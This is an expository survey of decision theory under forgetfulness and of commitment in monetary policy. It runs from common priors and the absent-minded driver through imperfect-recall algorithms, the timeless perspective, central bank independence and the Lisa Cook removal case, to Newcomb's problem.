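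One half of the proof shows that a common prior rules out a bet that everyone always expects to gain from. With a common prior, each person's ex ante expected gain is an average of her interim expected gains. If these were all positive, everyone's ex ante gain would be positive too, which is impossible because the payments add up to zero. The other half shows that such a bet exists when there is no common prior. Each person's beliefs are consistent with a set of priors. If two people's sets have no member in common, a standard theorem in geometry guarantees a flat boundary that separates them, and the equation of that boundary gives the payments of a bet that both would accept.

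Bonanno and Nehring found such a bet for Gul's example. In units of one hundredth, the ticket pays as follows.

| | Brother's estimate is 40 percent | Brother's estimate is 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 22 |
| No rain | 20 | 2 |

The woman knows the row and considers the columns equally likely, so she values the ticket at 11 in either row. Her brother knows the column and values the ticket at 12 in either column. If he buys it from her for 11.5, both expect to gain 0.5. No court could settle this bet, because the payment depends on his private estimate, but the bet still shows that their beliefs are inconsistent with a common prior. We could not show this with Aumann's theorem, because there is no uncertain event for which both of their probabilities are common knowledge.

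The test answers Gul's claim that the assumption has no meaning without an earlier stage, but it gives no reason to think that real people pass it. It can also fail when there are infinitely many states, since there can then be no common prior and yet no such bet. Bonanno and Nehring found that recovering Aumann's result about correlated equilibrium also requires assuming that nobody is certain of anything false and that this is common belief.

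Asking people about their beliefs may not settle the matter either. Lipman's *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* (2003) showed that if people's priors differ but rule out the same states, then for any finite level, some model with a common prior matches their beliefs about beliefs up to that level. The woman and her brother could answer a hundred levels of questions, and their answers would still be consistent with a common prior. Only common knowledge, which covers every level, can rule one out.

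### Choosing the prior for a hypothetical stage

Dekel and Gul concluded that ex ante efficiency, like the common prior, is not a sensible notion where no real ex ante stage existed. The betting test still allows a limited use of ex ante efficiency. If several people's beliefs fit a common prior, that prior is unique given their common knowledge. They could in principle calculate it from their present beliefs and use it to judge plans, even if nobody ever held it.

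If people's beliefs fit no common prior, somebody has to choose the prior used to judge whether they are better off ex ante. If each person's own prior were used instead, the two people who bet at 0.55 would both count as better off, although the bet only moves money from one to the other.

The choice matters most when a plan requires someone to give something up because of what might have happened. In the example of the two people who could share a prize of 100, both would have agreed in advance to an equal split at even odds, but a person with a 75 percent chance of winning would have refused it. If the "draw" was instead an accident of birth, telling the lucky person to share because he would have agreed beforehand assumes particular odds, and there was no earlier stage at which anyone could have checked them. An updateless agent also needs a prior of this kind.

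A person judging her own plans faces a milder version of the problem, because she can usually remember what she used to believe. Bonanno and Nehring note that if she has perfect recall, requiring her earlier and later beliefs to share a prior amounts to requiring Bayesian updating. If she forgets, she may have no well-defined prior to update. They suggest treating her beliefs at different dates as if they belonged to different people, and calling the beliefs consistent if those people would never agree to disagree.

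## 1997–2026: Plans for a decision maker who forgets

In 1997, Piccione and Rubinstein showed that a person who forgets can come to disagree with his own plan, even though his prior and his goals never change. Their example is a driver who cannot tell one motorway exit from the next.

### The absent-minded driver

A man sits in a bar planning his drive home. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he will have to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed another. Both exits therefore belong to one information set, so his plan has to specify the same behavior at both.

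If he has no way to randomize, he can only plan to exit, which earns 0, or to continue, which earns 1. If he continues with probability p at each exit, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p². His expected payoff is then

U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

Now he reaches an exit. On every three such trips he will see the first exit three times and the second exit twice on average, so he believes with probability 0.6 that this is the first. Suppose he reconsiders his whole plan and can pick a new p for this exit and any later one. At the first exit a new plan is worth 4p − 3p², and at the second it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. On average it is worth

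0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p)

This is largest at p = 1/3. The new plan seems to be worth 1.8 and the old one 1.6. But a driver who used the new plan from the first exit onward would average only 1.

If his plan were 1/3, he would be more confident of being at the first exit and would want to change to 1/2. Further revisions settle at 4/9, the only plan he would not want to revise in this way, rather than returning to 2/3. Before he sets out, the expected payoff of that plan is about 1.19.

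Piccione and Rubinstein emphasised that the driver's time inconsistency is unusual. His tastes stay the same, unlike those of Strotz's planner, and he learns nothing by reaching an exit, because he knew in the bar that he was certain to reach one. They saw a conflict between two sensible principles: that he should keep a plan unless his information or preferences change, and that he should maximise his expected payoff given what he now believes.

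### Changing only the present turn

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no paradox. They argued that a driver at an exit can decide only what to do there. He should take his behaviour at the other exit as given, even though he knows he will reason the same way there. If he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, his options are as follows.

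| What he does now | Worth at the first exit (probability 0.6) | Worth at the second exit (probability 0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Continue | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |

Since the two actions are equally good, he has no reason to depart from his plan. Aumann and his co-authors called a plan planning-optimal if it is best at the outset, and action-optimal if he cannot gain by changing his present action while the rest of the plan stays fixed. Continuing with probability 2/3 is both in this example. But the calculation gives him no positive reason to choose 2/3, because every other probability looks just as good to him at that moment, as Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* points out.

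The agreement between the two standards is no accident. If his plan is to continue with probability q, then continuing now instead of exiting gains him

(4 − 6q) / (1 + q)

The numerator is the slope of U at q, and the denominator is the number of exits he expects to reach. So if he could gain by changing one action, he could also raise the plan's expected payoff by changing the plan slightly. The best plan must therefore be action-optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein, helped by discussions with Aumann, had already proved this for all decision problems of this kind, but they doubted that it settled the matter.

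The driver values his plan at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 on the road. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) explains the change with a passenger who doesn't choose the route. His car continues with probability 1/2 at each of two identical exits, so at the start he puts the chance of passing both at 1/4. At an exit he puts it at 1/3, because he may be at the second. Suppose someone offers him a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the car passes both. He expects to lose $5 by buying at the start and to gain $3.33 by buying at an exit. Both calculations are right, because a passenger who buys at exits also buys a second ticket whenever the car reaches the second exit, where the expected payout is $50. Over the whole trip he gains $5 on average.

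### The rejoinder

In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) answered several critics. They agreed that the paradox disappears if one assumes that the driver controls only his present action, but they saw no compelling reason to assume this. Aumann and his co-authors had said that a driver at one exit would need wizardry to control what he does at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein asked in return what "mysterious psychic process" leads a driver to treat a change of mind as a single event when he knows he may soon face identical circumstances.

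They also described a driver who consults a computer program at each exit. After the program gives its advice, he can replace the program with one that continues with some fixed probability from then on, which would let him control what he does at a later exit. If he believes he declined the offer at any earlier exit, a replacement that continues with probability 1/3 appears to raise his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who reasons this way accepts the replacement at the first exit, so his average payoff is 1.

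The economist and computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed that a driver who reconsiders should assume he is at the first exit. Under that assumption, the best plan is still 2/3. One possible defense is that he would have changed his plan at the first opportunity. Piccione and Rubinstein objected that this works only for a driver who wants to change. If he confirms his plan, he could just as well be at the second exit.

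Action-optimality is less helpful if the driver cannot randomize, because neither of his two possible plans is then action-optimal. If he plans always to continue, he is equally likely to be at either exit, and exiting now seems to be worth 2, compared with 1 for continuing. If he plans always to exit, he must be at the first exit, so he would rather continue and exit at the next. Aumann and his co-authors did not find this case particularly interesting, but Piccione and Rubinstein thought it showed the paradox in full strength, since a driver may have no way to randomize.

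The two sides disagreed less about what the driver should do. In their first paper, Piccione and Rubinstein had called commitment to the best ex ante plan "obviously the normative rule of behavior". In a blog post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asked why Aumann and his co-authors had not simply told the driver to remember or recompute that plan at each exit and carry it out.

### Stable plans that are not the best

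An action-optimal plan can also be bad. Suppose a man hides a spare key either under the doormat or behind a loose brick. When he needs it, he has forgotten which place he chose and has time to look in only one. Finding the key is worth 2 to him if it is behind the brick and 1 if it is under the doormat. He gets nothing if he looks in the wrong place.

The plan to use the doormat both times is action-optimal, because changing only the hiding place or only the search would leave him with nothing. Subgame perfection ruled out the bad plan in the earlier example of the woman whose later agent planned to throw away a payoff of 2. It cannot rule out the doormat plan, because the man does not know where the key is when he starts to look, so no subgame begins there.

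He would do better to change both choices while he is hiding the key, but it is unclear whether he can. Battigalli argued that he cannot if his later self will see nothing unusual and assume that he kept to the original plan. Under Battigalli's definition, a person who reconsiders may change her present action and her choices at information sets that the old plan would never have reached, but she must take the rest of the plan as fixed. Every optimal plan passes this test, but so does the worse plan of using the doormat.

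The disagreement is clearer in a game from Piccione and Rubinstein that Halpern and Pass (2022) use in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*. A woman sees the result of a fair coin toss and can either stop, which earns her 2, or go on. If she goes on, she forgets the result and then has to name it.

| Result of the toss | She names heads | She names tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 3 | −6 |
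| Tails | −2 | 4 |

The decision maker's best plan is to stop after heads, go on after tails, and name tails. It earns 3 on average. But once she has seen heads, she would rather go on and name heads, which would earn her 3 instead of 2. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore call the plan time inconsistent.

In Battigalli's view, she should stop as planned, because if she goes on, she will later believe that she followed her plan, infer that the coin landed tails, and lose 6. Piccione and Rubinstein replied that someone who cannot pass on information may still be able to pass on an order. For example, an officer in the field may be unable to describe the enemy's position to the gunners but able to tell them when to fire.

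Halpern and Pass point out that if the woman could switch plans after heads and keep the old one after tails, she would name the coin's side correctly in both cases. She would in effect remember the toss, so the information set would no longer describe what she knows. They therefore define two versions of sequential equilibrium, which coincide under perfect recall. In the ex ante version, players commit to their strategies before the game and consider only alternatives that respect the information sets. In the interim version, players can reconsider during the game, and Halpern and Pass analyse this by constructing a related game in which switching causes fewer problems.

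The woman also has to remember her plan. Suppose she earned 3 for naming either result correctly and −6 for naming either incorrectly. She could then do equally well by planning to stop after heads or planning to stop after tails. If she forgot which plan she had chosen, she could not recover it by working out the best plan again. Guessing would earn her −1.5 on average, so she would do better to stop whatever the coin showed.

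### Matching beliefs to decisions

The driver's belief that he is at the first exit with probability 0.6 comes from counting how often he reaches each exit. Piccione and Rubinstein also considered a second rule, which divides the probability of each complete route equally among the exits along it. Philosophers later debated a similar choice in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters toss a fair coin and wake a woman once if it lands heads or twice if it lands tails, making her forget the first waking before the second. Those who count wakings say that when she wakes, she should put the chance of heads at 1/3, while others say it should stay at 1/2.

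Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that the second answer can cost money. Suppose that at every waking, someone offers her a bet that wins 1.1 if the coin landed heads and loses 1 if it landed tails. If she considers heads and tails equally likely, the bet looks favourable, so she accepts it each time. She wins 1.1 once after heads and loses 1 twice after tails, for an average loss of 0.45.

But her mistake depends on her decision theory as well as her beliefs. An agent who follows causal decision theory counts only what her present act will cause, so she treats her choice at the other waking as fixed. An agent who follows evidential decision theory also treats her present choice as evidence of what she does in the same situation at other times, so if she accepts now, she expects to accept at both wakings. The table shows her expected gain from accepting this bet, and from accepting a better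 one that wins 3 instead of 1.1.

| How she judges the bet | Wins 1.1 on heads | Wins 3 on heads |
|---|---|---|
| In advance | −0.45 | 0.50 |
| Causal, with heads at 1/3 | −0.30 | 0.33 |
| Evidential, with heads at 1/2 | −0.45 | 0.50 |
| Causal, with heads at 1/2 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Evidential, with heads at 1/3 | −0.97 | −0.33 |

The first two combinations of belief and decision theory always agree with the ex ante judgement about whether to accept. A causal agent considers one waking at a time, so her beliefs have to account for the second by giving tails extra weight. An evidential agent already counts both wakings when she works out what accepting would cost, so if she also gives tails extra weight, she counts the second waking twice.

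*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) builds on work by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer that develops these two pairings. It pairs the rule that counts visits, "generalized thirding", with causal decision theory, and the other rule, "generalized double halving", with evidential decision theory. Each pairing defines a kind of equilibrium for a person who forgets. Every plan that is best ex ante is an evidential equilibrium, and every evidential equilibrium is a causal one.

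For the driver, the causal pairing is the calculation that Aumann and his co-authors recommended. The evidential pairing also leads to 2/3, because it values each p at exactly U(p). An evidential driver who instead counted visits would continue with a probability of about 0.53 and receive an average payoff of about 1.28.

The two kinds of equilibrium differ only if someone can reach the same information set twice. Suppose a traveller at a crossroads can turn left, turn right or stop. He earns 5 if he turns left and then turns right at a second crossroads, which he cannot tell from the first. Every other route earns nothing. Always stopping is a causal equilibrium, because changing his choice at only one crossroads would not earn him the 5. It is not an evidential equilibrium, because tossing a coin between left and right at every crossroads would earn him 1.25 on average. The plan to use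 the doormat is an equilibrium of both kinds.

### How hard it is to find the best plan

The driver's ex ante payoff is a polynomial in one probability. In larger problems it is a polynomial in all the probabilities that make up the plan, and Tewolde and colleagues show that any polynomial can arise this way. Finding the best plan is therefore as hard as maximising a polynomial, which is NP-hard. Computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding the best plan is NP-hard even for trees that are three moves deep and have a single information set. With perfect recall, however, an algorithm can find a lone player's best plan in polynomial time.

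Causal equilibria are easier to find. Tewolde and colleagues proved that they are exactly the first-order stationary points of the ex ante payoff, known as Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points. At such a point, no small permitted change to the probabilities raises the payoff in proportion to the size of the change. This is because, as with the driver, the gain from changing a single action is the slope of the ex ante payoff divided by the expected number of visits. An algorithm can therefore look for a causal equilibrium by repeatedly moving the plan in the direction that raises the ex ante payoff fastest. But a stationary point need not be a maximum. Always stopping is a stationary point for the traveller, because he can gain only by making both left and right more likely.

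Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, bring together the known results for approximate solutions.

| What a lone player looks for | Modest precision | Very high precision |
|---|---|---|
| A plan that reaches a target payoff | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| An evidential equilibrium | Polynomial time, if the number of actions at each information set is limited | PLS-complete |
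| A causal equilibrium | Polynomial time | CLS-complete |

PLS and CLS are classes of problems that one can solve through repeated local improvements, though this may take extremely many steps. Researchers think NP-complete problems are harder than those in either class.

A game between a forgetful player and an opponent may have no equilibrium in behavioural strategies, as in the example that Hillas and Kvasov adapted from Kuhn. Computer scientists believe that deciding whether a game of this kind has such an equilibrium is harder than solving NP-complete problems.

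### Algorithms tested on 61 problems

Until recently, researchers analysed these problems with pen and paper. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the first set of benchmark problems and used it to generate 61 test cases. Some involve an AI system that cannot tell whether it is being tested in a simulation or used in the real world. Others involve identifying members of a group under privacy rules, such as a medical system that looks for blood donors but must delete what it learned about the people it turned down. The rest are random decision problems.

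They compared three approaches. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, searches for the best plan and, if it finishes, guarantees that the plan it found is the best. Projected gradient descent and its variants follow the slope of the ex ante payoff towards a causal equilibrium. Regret matching, which had already succeeded in large two-player games such as poker, also looks for a causal equilibrium. For each action, it keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the mixture it used, judged by the slopes of the ex ante payoff. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals.

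Regret matching can work quickly in the driver's problem. If it starts with an even chance of continuing, its next probabilities of continuing are 1, 0.25, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.67.

Gurobi converged only on tiny problems. Gradient descent could handle much larger ones, but regret matching was consistently faster, typically by many orders of magnitude, and its payoffs were at least as high and often higher. On problems where Gurobi did not finish, there was no proven optimum to compare with, so the plans that regret matching found may not be the best ones.

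## 1999–2026: Commitment in monetary policy practice

The absent-minded driver would do better if he could act on what had happened earlier in his trip. A central bank can remember its past, but under discretion it has no reason to act on it. Around 1999, economists showed that ignoring the past does harm even when the bank doesn't want to push output above normal.

In the original inflation model, a central bank that aims only for normal output needs no rule, because discretion then produces the inflation it wants. Mervyn King of the Bank of England argued on this basis that the right output target was enough. Svensson and Woodford (2003), in *Implementing Optimal Policy through Inflation-Forecast Targeting*, replied that this conclusion depends on the simple model. In their New Keynesian model, firms change their prices only occasionally, so a firm setting a price today cares about inflation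 over the coming years and about what the bank will do later.

### A promise about next year

In a simplified version of their model, inflation in year t is

πₜ = βπᵉₜ₊₁ + κyₜ + uₜ

Here πₜ is the distance of inflation from its target, πᵉₜ₊₁ is what people expect that distance to be next year, and yₜ is the output gap. The cost shock uₜ, such as a jump in retailers' margins, raises prices without changing the best level of output. The weight on next year is β, and the effect of output on inflation is κ. The bank aims to minimize the discounted sum of π² + λy².

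After a cost shock, the bank cannot have both inflation on target and normal output. With discretion, it takes expected inflation as given, and its best choice satisfies

πₜ = −(λ/κ) yₜ

Suppose instead that it plans every year in advance and considers slightly higher inflation in year t, with inflation in all other years unchanged. For each extra unit of inflation, output can be 1/κ higher in year t. But people will see this inflation coming a year earlier, so output in year t − 1 has to be β/κ lower to stop prices from rising faster then. A bank with discretion ignores the second effect because year t − 1 is over. Counting both effects gives

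πₜ = −(λ/κ)(yₜ − yₜ₋₁)

A central bank acting with discretion therefore ties inflation to the output gap, while one that commits to a plan ties it to the change in the gap from the previous year. In the first year, the plan has no earlier year to consider, so the bank treats the previous gap as zero.

The table shows what happens after an unexpected cost shock of 4 that lasts one year, with λ and κ equal to 1 and β so close to 1 that discounting doesn't matter.

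| | Inflation, discretion | Output gap, discretion | Inflation, commitment | Output gap, commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2 | −2 | 1.53 | −1.53 |
| Year 2 | 0 | 0 | −0.94 | −0.58 |
| Year 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Year 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.09 |

The total loss is 8 under discretion and 6.1 under commitment. The bank needs a smaller recession under commitment because firms raise their prices less in year 1 when it promises to hold inflation below target after the shock has passed. The later shortfalls in inflation add up to 1.53, so the price level ends where it began.

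When year 2 arrives, the shock is gone, and the bank could have both inflation on target and normal output. Keeping its promise brings a loss of 1.4 from then on, while breaking it brings no loss if nobody's trust is at stake. Svensson and Woodford call a decision procedure purely forward-looking if it considers only what can still happen. No such procedure can carry out the better plan, although most people would probably think it a virtue in a central bank to be purely forward-looking. Svensson and Woodford left it to later research to determine how much this matters in more realistic models.

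### The timeless perspective

The plan's first year is an exception. If the bank planned again in year 2, it would treat that year as the new first year and drop its old promise. The exception is even more tempting for a bank that wants output above normal, because its best plan begins with one-time surprise inflation.

Michael Woodford proposed that the bank follow the rule it would have chosen to commit to long ago. This "timeless perspective" does not treat today as a special starting date, so the bank ties inflation to the change in the gap from the start, for example by using last year's actual gap instead of zero. If it planned again next year on the same principle, it would choose the same rule. Svensson and Woodford argue that a bank that allows itself one last surprise today would find another just as appealing later. They also admit that the bank could still gain by deviating, and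 they do not model what stops it. They claim only that an institution can more credibly feel bound by a past commitment when its own earlier reasoning doesn't justify breaking it.

The timeless rule can do worse than discretion when judged from the date the bank adopts it. Suppose a shock last year hit a bank with discretion and left an output gap of −2, and the bank now adopts the rule. It has to hold inflation at −1.24 and the output gap at −0.76 this year, and smaller shortfalls follow. The total loss is about 2.5, whereas under discretion the economy would return to normal at once. The rule makes the bank act as if it had promised this policy last year, but it made no such promise and so got no benefit from one. The rule does reduce the loss from each later shock of this size from 8 to 6.1, if shocks are unpredictable and equally likely to raise or lower costs. The bank therefore has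 to expect at least two more such shocks for the rule to be worth adopting, and more if it discounts the future heavily.

Svensson and Woodford could reply that accepting this loss makes the bank's later promises easier to believe. That may be true, but it is an argument about reputation, and it holds only if the public infers that the bank will keep those promises too.

### Policies that stay tolerable

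Brendon and Ellison (2018), in *Time-Consistently Undominated Policies*, criticize the timeless rule on different grounds. They compare it with other policies that a bank could follow forever. Suppose a bank wants an output gap of 2 and gives each year 0.9 times the weight of the year before, with λ and κ still equal to 1 and no shocks. Because of this discounting, steady inflation of π keeps output 0.1π above normal. The losses below are weighted averages per year.

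| Policy | Inflation in year 1 | Inflation much later | Loss judged in year 1 | Loss judged much later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan as of year 1 | 1.21 | 0 | 3.76 | 4.00 |
| Timeless perspective | 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Best constant inflation | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Discretion | 1.82 | 1.82 | 6.61 | 6.61 |

The timeless rule copies the distant years of the best plan. Policy in those years was chosen to improve the outcome in year 1, so a bank that copies it without having had that year 1 accepts the drawbacks without the benefit. Constant inflation of 0.20 is better in every year. The difference here is only 1 percent, so the result matters more in principle than for the conduct of actual central banks.

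No policy can be best as judged in every year, so Brendon and Ellison look for one that is never clearly bad. They count a policy as dominated if some alternative is better at every present and future date, or if the policy is not the best choice in some smaller set of options within which no time inconsistency arises. A policy that is never dominated in either way is time-consistently undominated. In the example, treating all dates alike singles out the constant rate of 0.20.

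In general, the bank keeps honouring old promises but gives them less weight as they age, at a rate close to its discount factor. In the best plan as of year 1, their weight hardly falls. The difference matters more outside monetary policy. In some models of social insurance, the best plan at the outset eventually drives almost everybody's consumption towards zero, although the government cares about everyone equally. Under Brendon and Ellison's criterion, the distribution of consumption stays stable.

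Their proposal still requires commitment. They assume that the policymaker has a commitment device and ask what it should commit to. A bank following the constant rate would gain from a surprise.

### Promises that are partly kept

Davide Debortoli and Ricardo Nunes relaxed that assumption in 2010. In their models of "loose commitment", policymakers make new plans at random intervals, perhaps because a new governor arrives, and everyone knows that this may happen.

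In the example of the cost shock of 4, a promise helps even if the bank might not keep it. Suppose that each year there is an even chance that the bank drops its earlier promises. Firms then give only half weight to the inflation it has promised for next year. The best plan lets inflation reach 1.75 in year 1, and the expected loss is 7.0, about halfway between the losses under discretion and full commitment. If the chance of keeping the promise each year is 90 percent, the expected loss is 6.3, and the bank gets about nine tenths of the gain from full commitment.

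### Do independent central banks have lower inflation?

In most countries, the closest thing to a commitment device is the central bank's legal independence. In 1993 Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 and found a strong negative correlation between central bank independence and average inflation. Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent banks, averaged about 3 percent inflation. Italy, New Zealand and Spain, where governments had much more control, averaged between 7 and 9 percent. Independence had no visible relation to growth or unemployment, or to how much they varied. This was a better result than Rogoff's theory implied, since his conservative banker lowers inflation but makes output less stable.

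Other studies weakened the evidence that central bank independence lowers inflation. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that a bank's legal independence was a poor predictor of inflation in developing countries. The turnover of governors was a better predictor there, which suggests that many governments ignored the law. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron reported in 1997 that independence mattered little once they allowed for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan reached different conclusions in two 2010 papers. In one, they pooled 59 earlier studies and found a real effect even after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. In the other, they used data on more than 100 countries and found no general relationship.

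It is harder to show that central bank independence causes low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that both come from political support for stable prices, especially from the financial industry. Germans who remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 would have punished a government for inflation whatever the law said about their central bank. Comparing inflation before and after a reform doesn't isolate the effect of independence either, because a government that makes its central bank independent has often already decided to bring inflation down. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2008 that such reforms lowered inflation most in countries with moderately strong limits on those in power. The reforms changed little where these limits were weak, and countries with strong limits had little need for them.

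Britain came closer to an experiment in May 1997, when its new government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates. Mark Spiegel, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found that the inflation expectations implied by British bond prices fell by roughly half a percentage point. Investors evidently expected the change to constrain monetary policy. But this is one announcement in one country, and the fall in expectations doesn't show what independence later achieved.

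### The Federal Reserve's promise to overshoot

In August 2020 the Federal Reserve made a promise of the kind the New Keynesian model recommends. It expected interest rates to be near zero for much of the coming years, leaving little room to cut them. According to the Federal Reserve's *Guide to changes in the 2020 Statement on Longer-Run Goals* (2020), its policymakers now sought inflation that averages 2 percent over time. After inflation had been below 2 percent for a long period, they would "likely aim to achieve inflation moderately above 2 percent for some time".

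The promise was meant to work by raising expected inflation. If a firm can borrow at zero and expects inflation of 1.5 percent, its real interest rate is −1.5 percent. If it expects 2.5 percent, the real rate is −2.5 percent, although the central bank has not changed its own rate. But once the economy has recovered, the bank would rather have inflation of 2 percent, so to keep its promise it has to respond to a past shortfall that no longer affects its forecasts.

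This was a loose commitment in the ordinary sense of the word. Brookings' *What do changes in the Fed's longer-run goals and monetary strategy statement* points out that the Fed did not specify the period over which it would average inflation or how large the overshoot would be. The Fed also promised to make up only for inflation that was too low, and it planned to review its strategy about every five years. An outsider would have found it very hard to prove that the Fed had broken its promise.

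The Fed's promise to let inflation overshoot its target was never tested, because within months inflation was rising towards its highest level in 40 years. Jerome Powell (2025), then the Fed's chair, announced in *Monetary Policy and the Fed's Framework Review* that the bank was dropping the "makeup" strategy and returning to flexible inflation targeting, under which it does not try to compensate for past misses. He said that the idea of a deliberate overshoot had "proved irrelevant" and that there had been "nothing intentional or moderate" about the inflation that arrived. He also noted that interest rates were by then well above zero.

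The bank withdrew a promise written for conditions that had not lasted, and it did so at a review it had announced in advance. This is not a clear case of time inconsistency, because the bank didn't wait for people to act on the promise and then break it to gain an advantage. The episode shows how hard it is to write a lasting promise when nobody can list the conditions it will have to cover, which was Rogoff's objection to a monetary rule in the constitution. It may also make the next such promise less persuasive, because people now know that a makeup strategy can be dropped at a five-year review.

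In the same speech, Powell said that policymakers decide solely by the data and what they imply for the outlook and the balance of risks. Taken literally, this procedure is purely forward-looking. He also said that well-anchored expectations had helped bring inflation down without a sharp rise in unemployment. If he is right, the public trusted the 2 percent target even though no law or contract bound the Federal Reserve to it. But his account alone is not enough to distinguish the effect of that trust from other causes of the fall in inflation, such as the end of supply disruptions after the pandemic.

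### Can a president dismiss a governor?

McCallum objected that a government can undo its contract with a central banker. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve 14-year terms, and a president may remove them only "for cause". No president had tried to do so until August 2025, when Donald Trump, who wanted lower interest rates, announced that he was removing Governor Lisa Cook. He cited allegations that she had made false statements on mortgage applications before she took office. She denied them and sued.

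The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports that on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to let Governor Cook stay in office while her case continues. The majority held that the limits on removing governors are constitutional, that the president must give a governor notice and a chance to answer the charges, and that courts can review a removal and keep the governor in office in the meantime. On the same day, the Court struck down similar protection for the heads of the Federal Trade Commission. The Federal Reserve was an exception because the majority placed it in the tradition of the early national banks.

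The ruling is relevant to Rogoff's argument that slow procedures may be enough protection, because the hearing and the court review make removal slow. More than a year after Trump's first attempt, Cook was still voting on interest rates. But the ruling was decided by a single vote, and Congress could repeal the protection.

The Court also didn't define "cause", the most important term, or decide whether Trump had cause to remove Cook. It said only that cause sets a substantial threshold, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. The less a president must show to remove a governor, the weaker the commitment. Much of the protection has come from people who used their positions to cause delay, as Rogoff thought somebody would have to. WDIY's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job for now* (2026) reports that the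 Justice Department dropped a criminal investigation of Powell after a Republican senator threatened to block the nominee to succeed him. Powell then stayed on as an ordinary governor, apparently to deny Trump another vacancy.

Choosing the delegate has not given Trump control either. In September 2026 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates under Kevin Warsh, whom Trump had appointed to succeed Powell (*Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry*, The Straits Times). An analyst quoted in that article thinks Trump blames the rest of the board for the increase. In October Trump ordered a new inquiry into Cook, with a closed hearing at the White House on 5 November, which the administration later moved to 14 December. Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026) reports that her lawyer said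 she would not attend unless the hearing was changed. If Trump tries to remove her again, the courts will probably have to decide what counts as cause for removal.

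## 2009–2026: Updateless choice compared with economic commitment

If governments can undo their own commitments, a decision maker who could carry out the best plan without a commitment would have an advantage. Updateless decision theory describes such a decision maker. Its supporters often explain it with Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

A woman can take an opaque box alone or take it along with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted she would take that box alone, and otherwise left it empty. Suppose the predictor is right 75 percent of the time, whichever choice she makes. People who take only the opaque box then average $750,000, and people who take both average $251,000, so an evidential agent takes only the opaque box. A causal agent takes both, because her choice cannot change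 what is in the opaque box, and the transparent one adds $1,000 in either case.

The predictor could be much less accurate than this. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, calculated that the two theories disagree once its average accuracy exceeds 50.05 percent. He would have taken both boxes however accurate the predictor was. He also pointed out that the "prediction" need not come before the choice, as long as the chooser cannot affect it. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, also defends taking both boxes, and argues that people could set up such a problem today without fantastic technology.

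### Monetary policy as a Newcomb problem

In *Rational expectations of government policy*, Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter (1982) applied Newcomb's problem to a government whose policy the public tries to forecast. In *An economic Newcomb problem*, Broome (1989) called the theory of rational expectations a perfect example of a practical Newcomb problem. In his version, the government decides whether to expand the money supply after the public has formed its expectations. The table shows the four outcomes, with utilities that Ziegler (2020) assigned in *Newcomb dilemma in development management*.

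| | Public expects no expansion | Public expects expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Government does not expand | No change (9) | Recession (0) |
| Government expands | Higher employment (10) | Inflation (1) |

The ranking is the same as in the inflation model, where a successful surprise was best and a sudden stop was worst. Expanding is better by 1 whatever the public expects, so a causal government expands. If the public is right 70 percent of the time, an evidential government values restraint at 0.7 × 9 = 6.3 and expansion at 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7, so it does not expand. With these utilities, the two theories disagree whenever the public is right more than 5/9 of the time.

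The philosopher Arif Ahmed denied that they would disagree. The public forecasts policy from evidence that the bank also has. He argued that once the bank has taken that evidence into account, its own choice gives it no further evidence about what the public expects, so an evidential bank would expand too. Ziegler accepts that this may remove the central bank's dilemma, but not the dilemma of a carmaker whose rivals try to forecast its research plans. Ahmed's argument requires the bank to know everything the public used and to see what it implies, which is a demanding assumption for a committee that is still deciding.

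### Is the public's forecast a prediction?

Policy can be correlated with earlier events. According to a post on Econlib, an economics website, changes in the money supply usually affect prices and output before the changes happen, because markets partly foresee them. But such a correlation doesn't show what people would have expected of a bank that was going to act differently.

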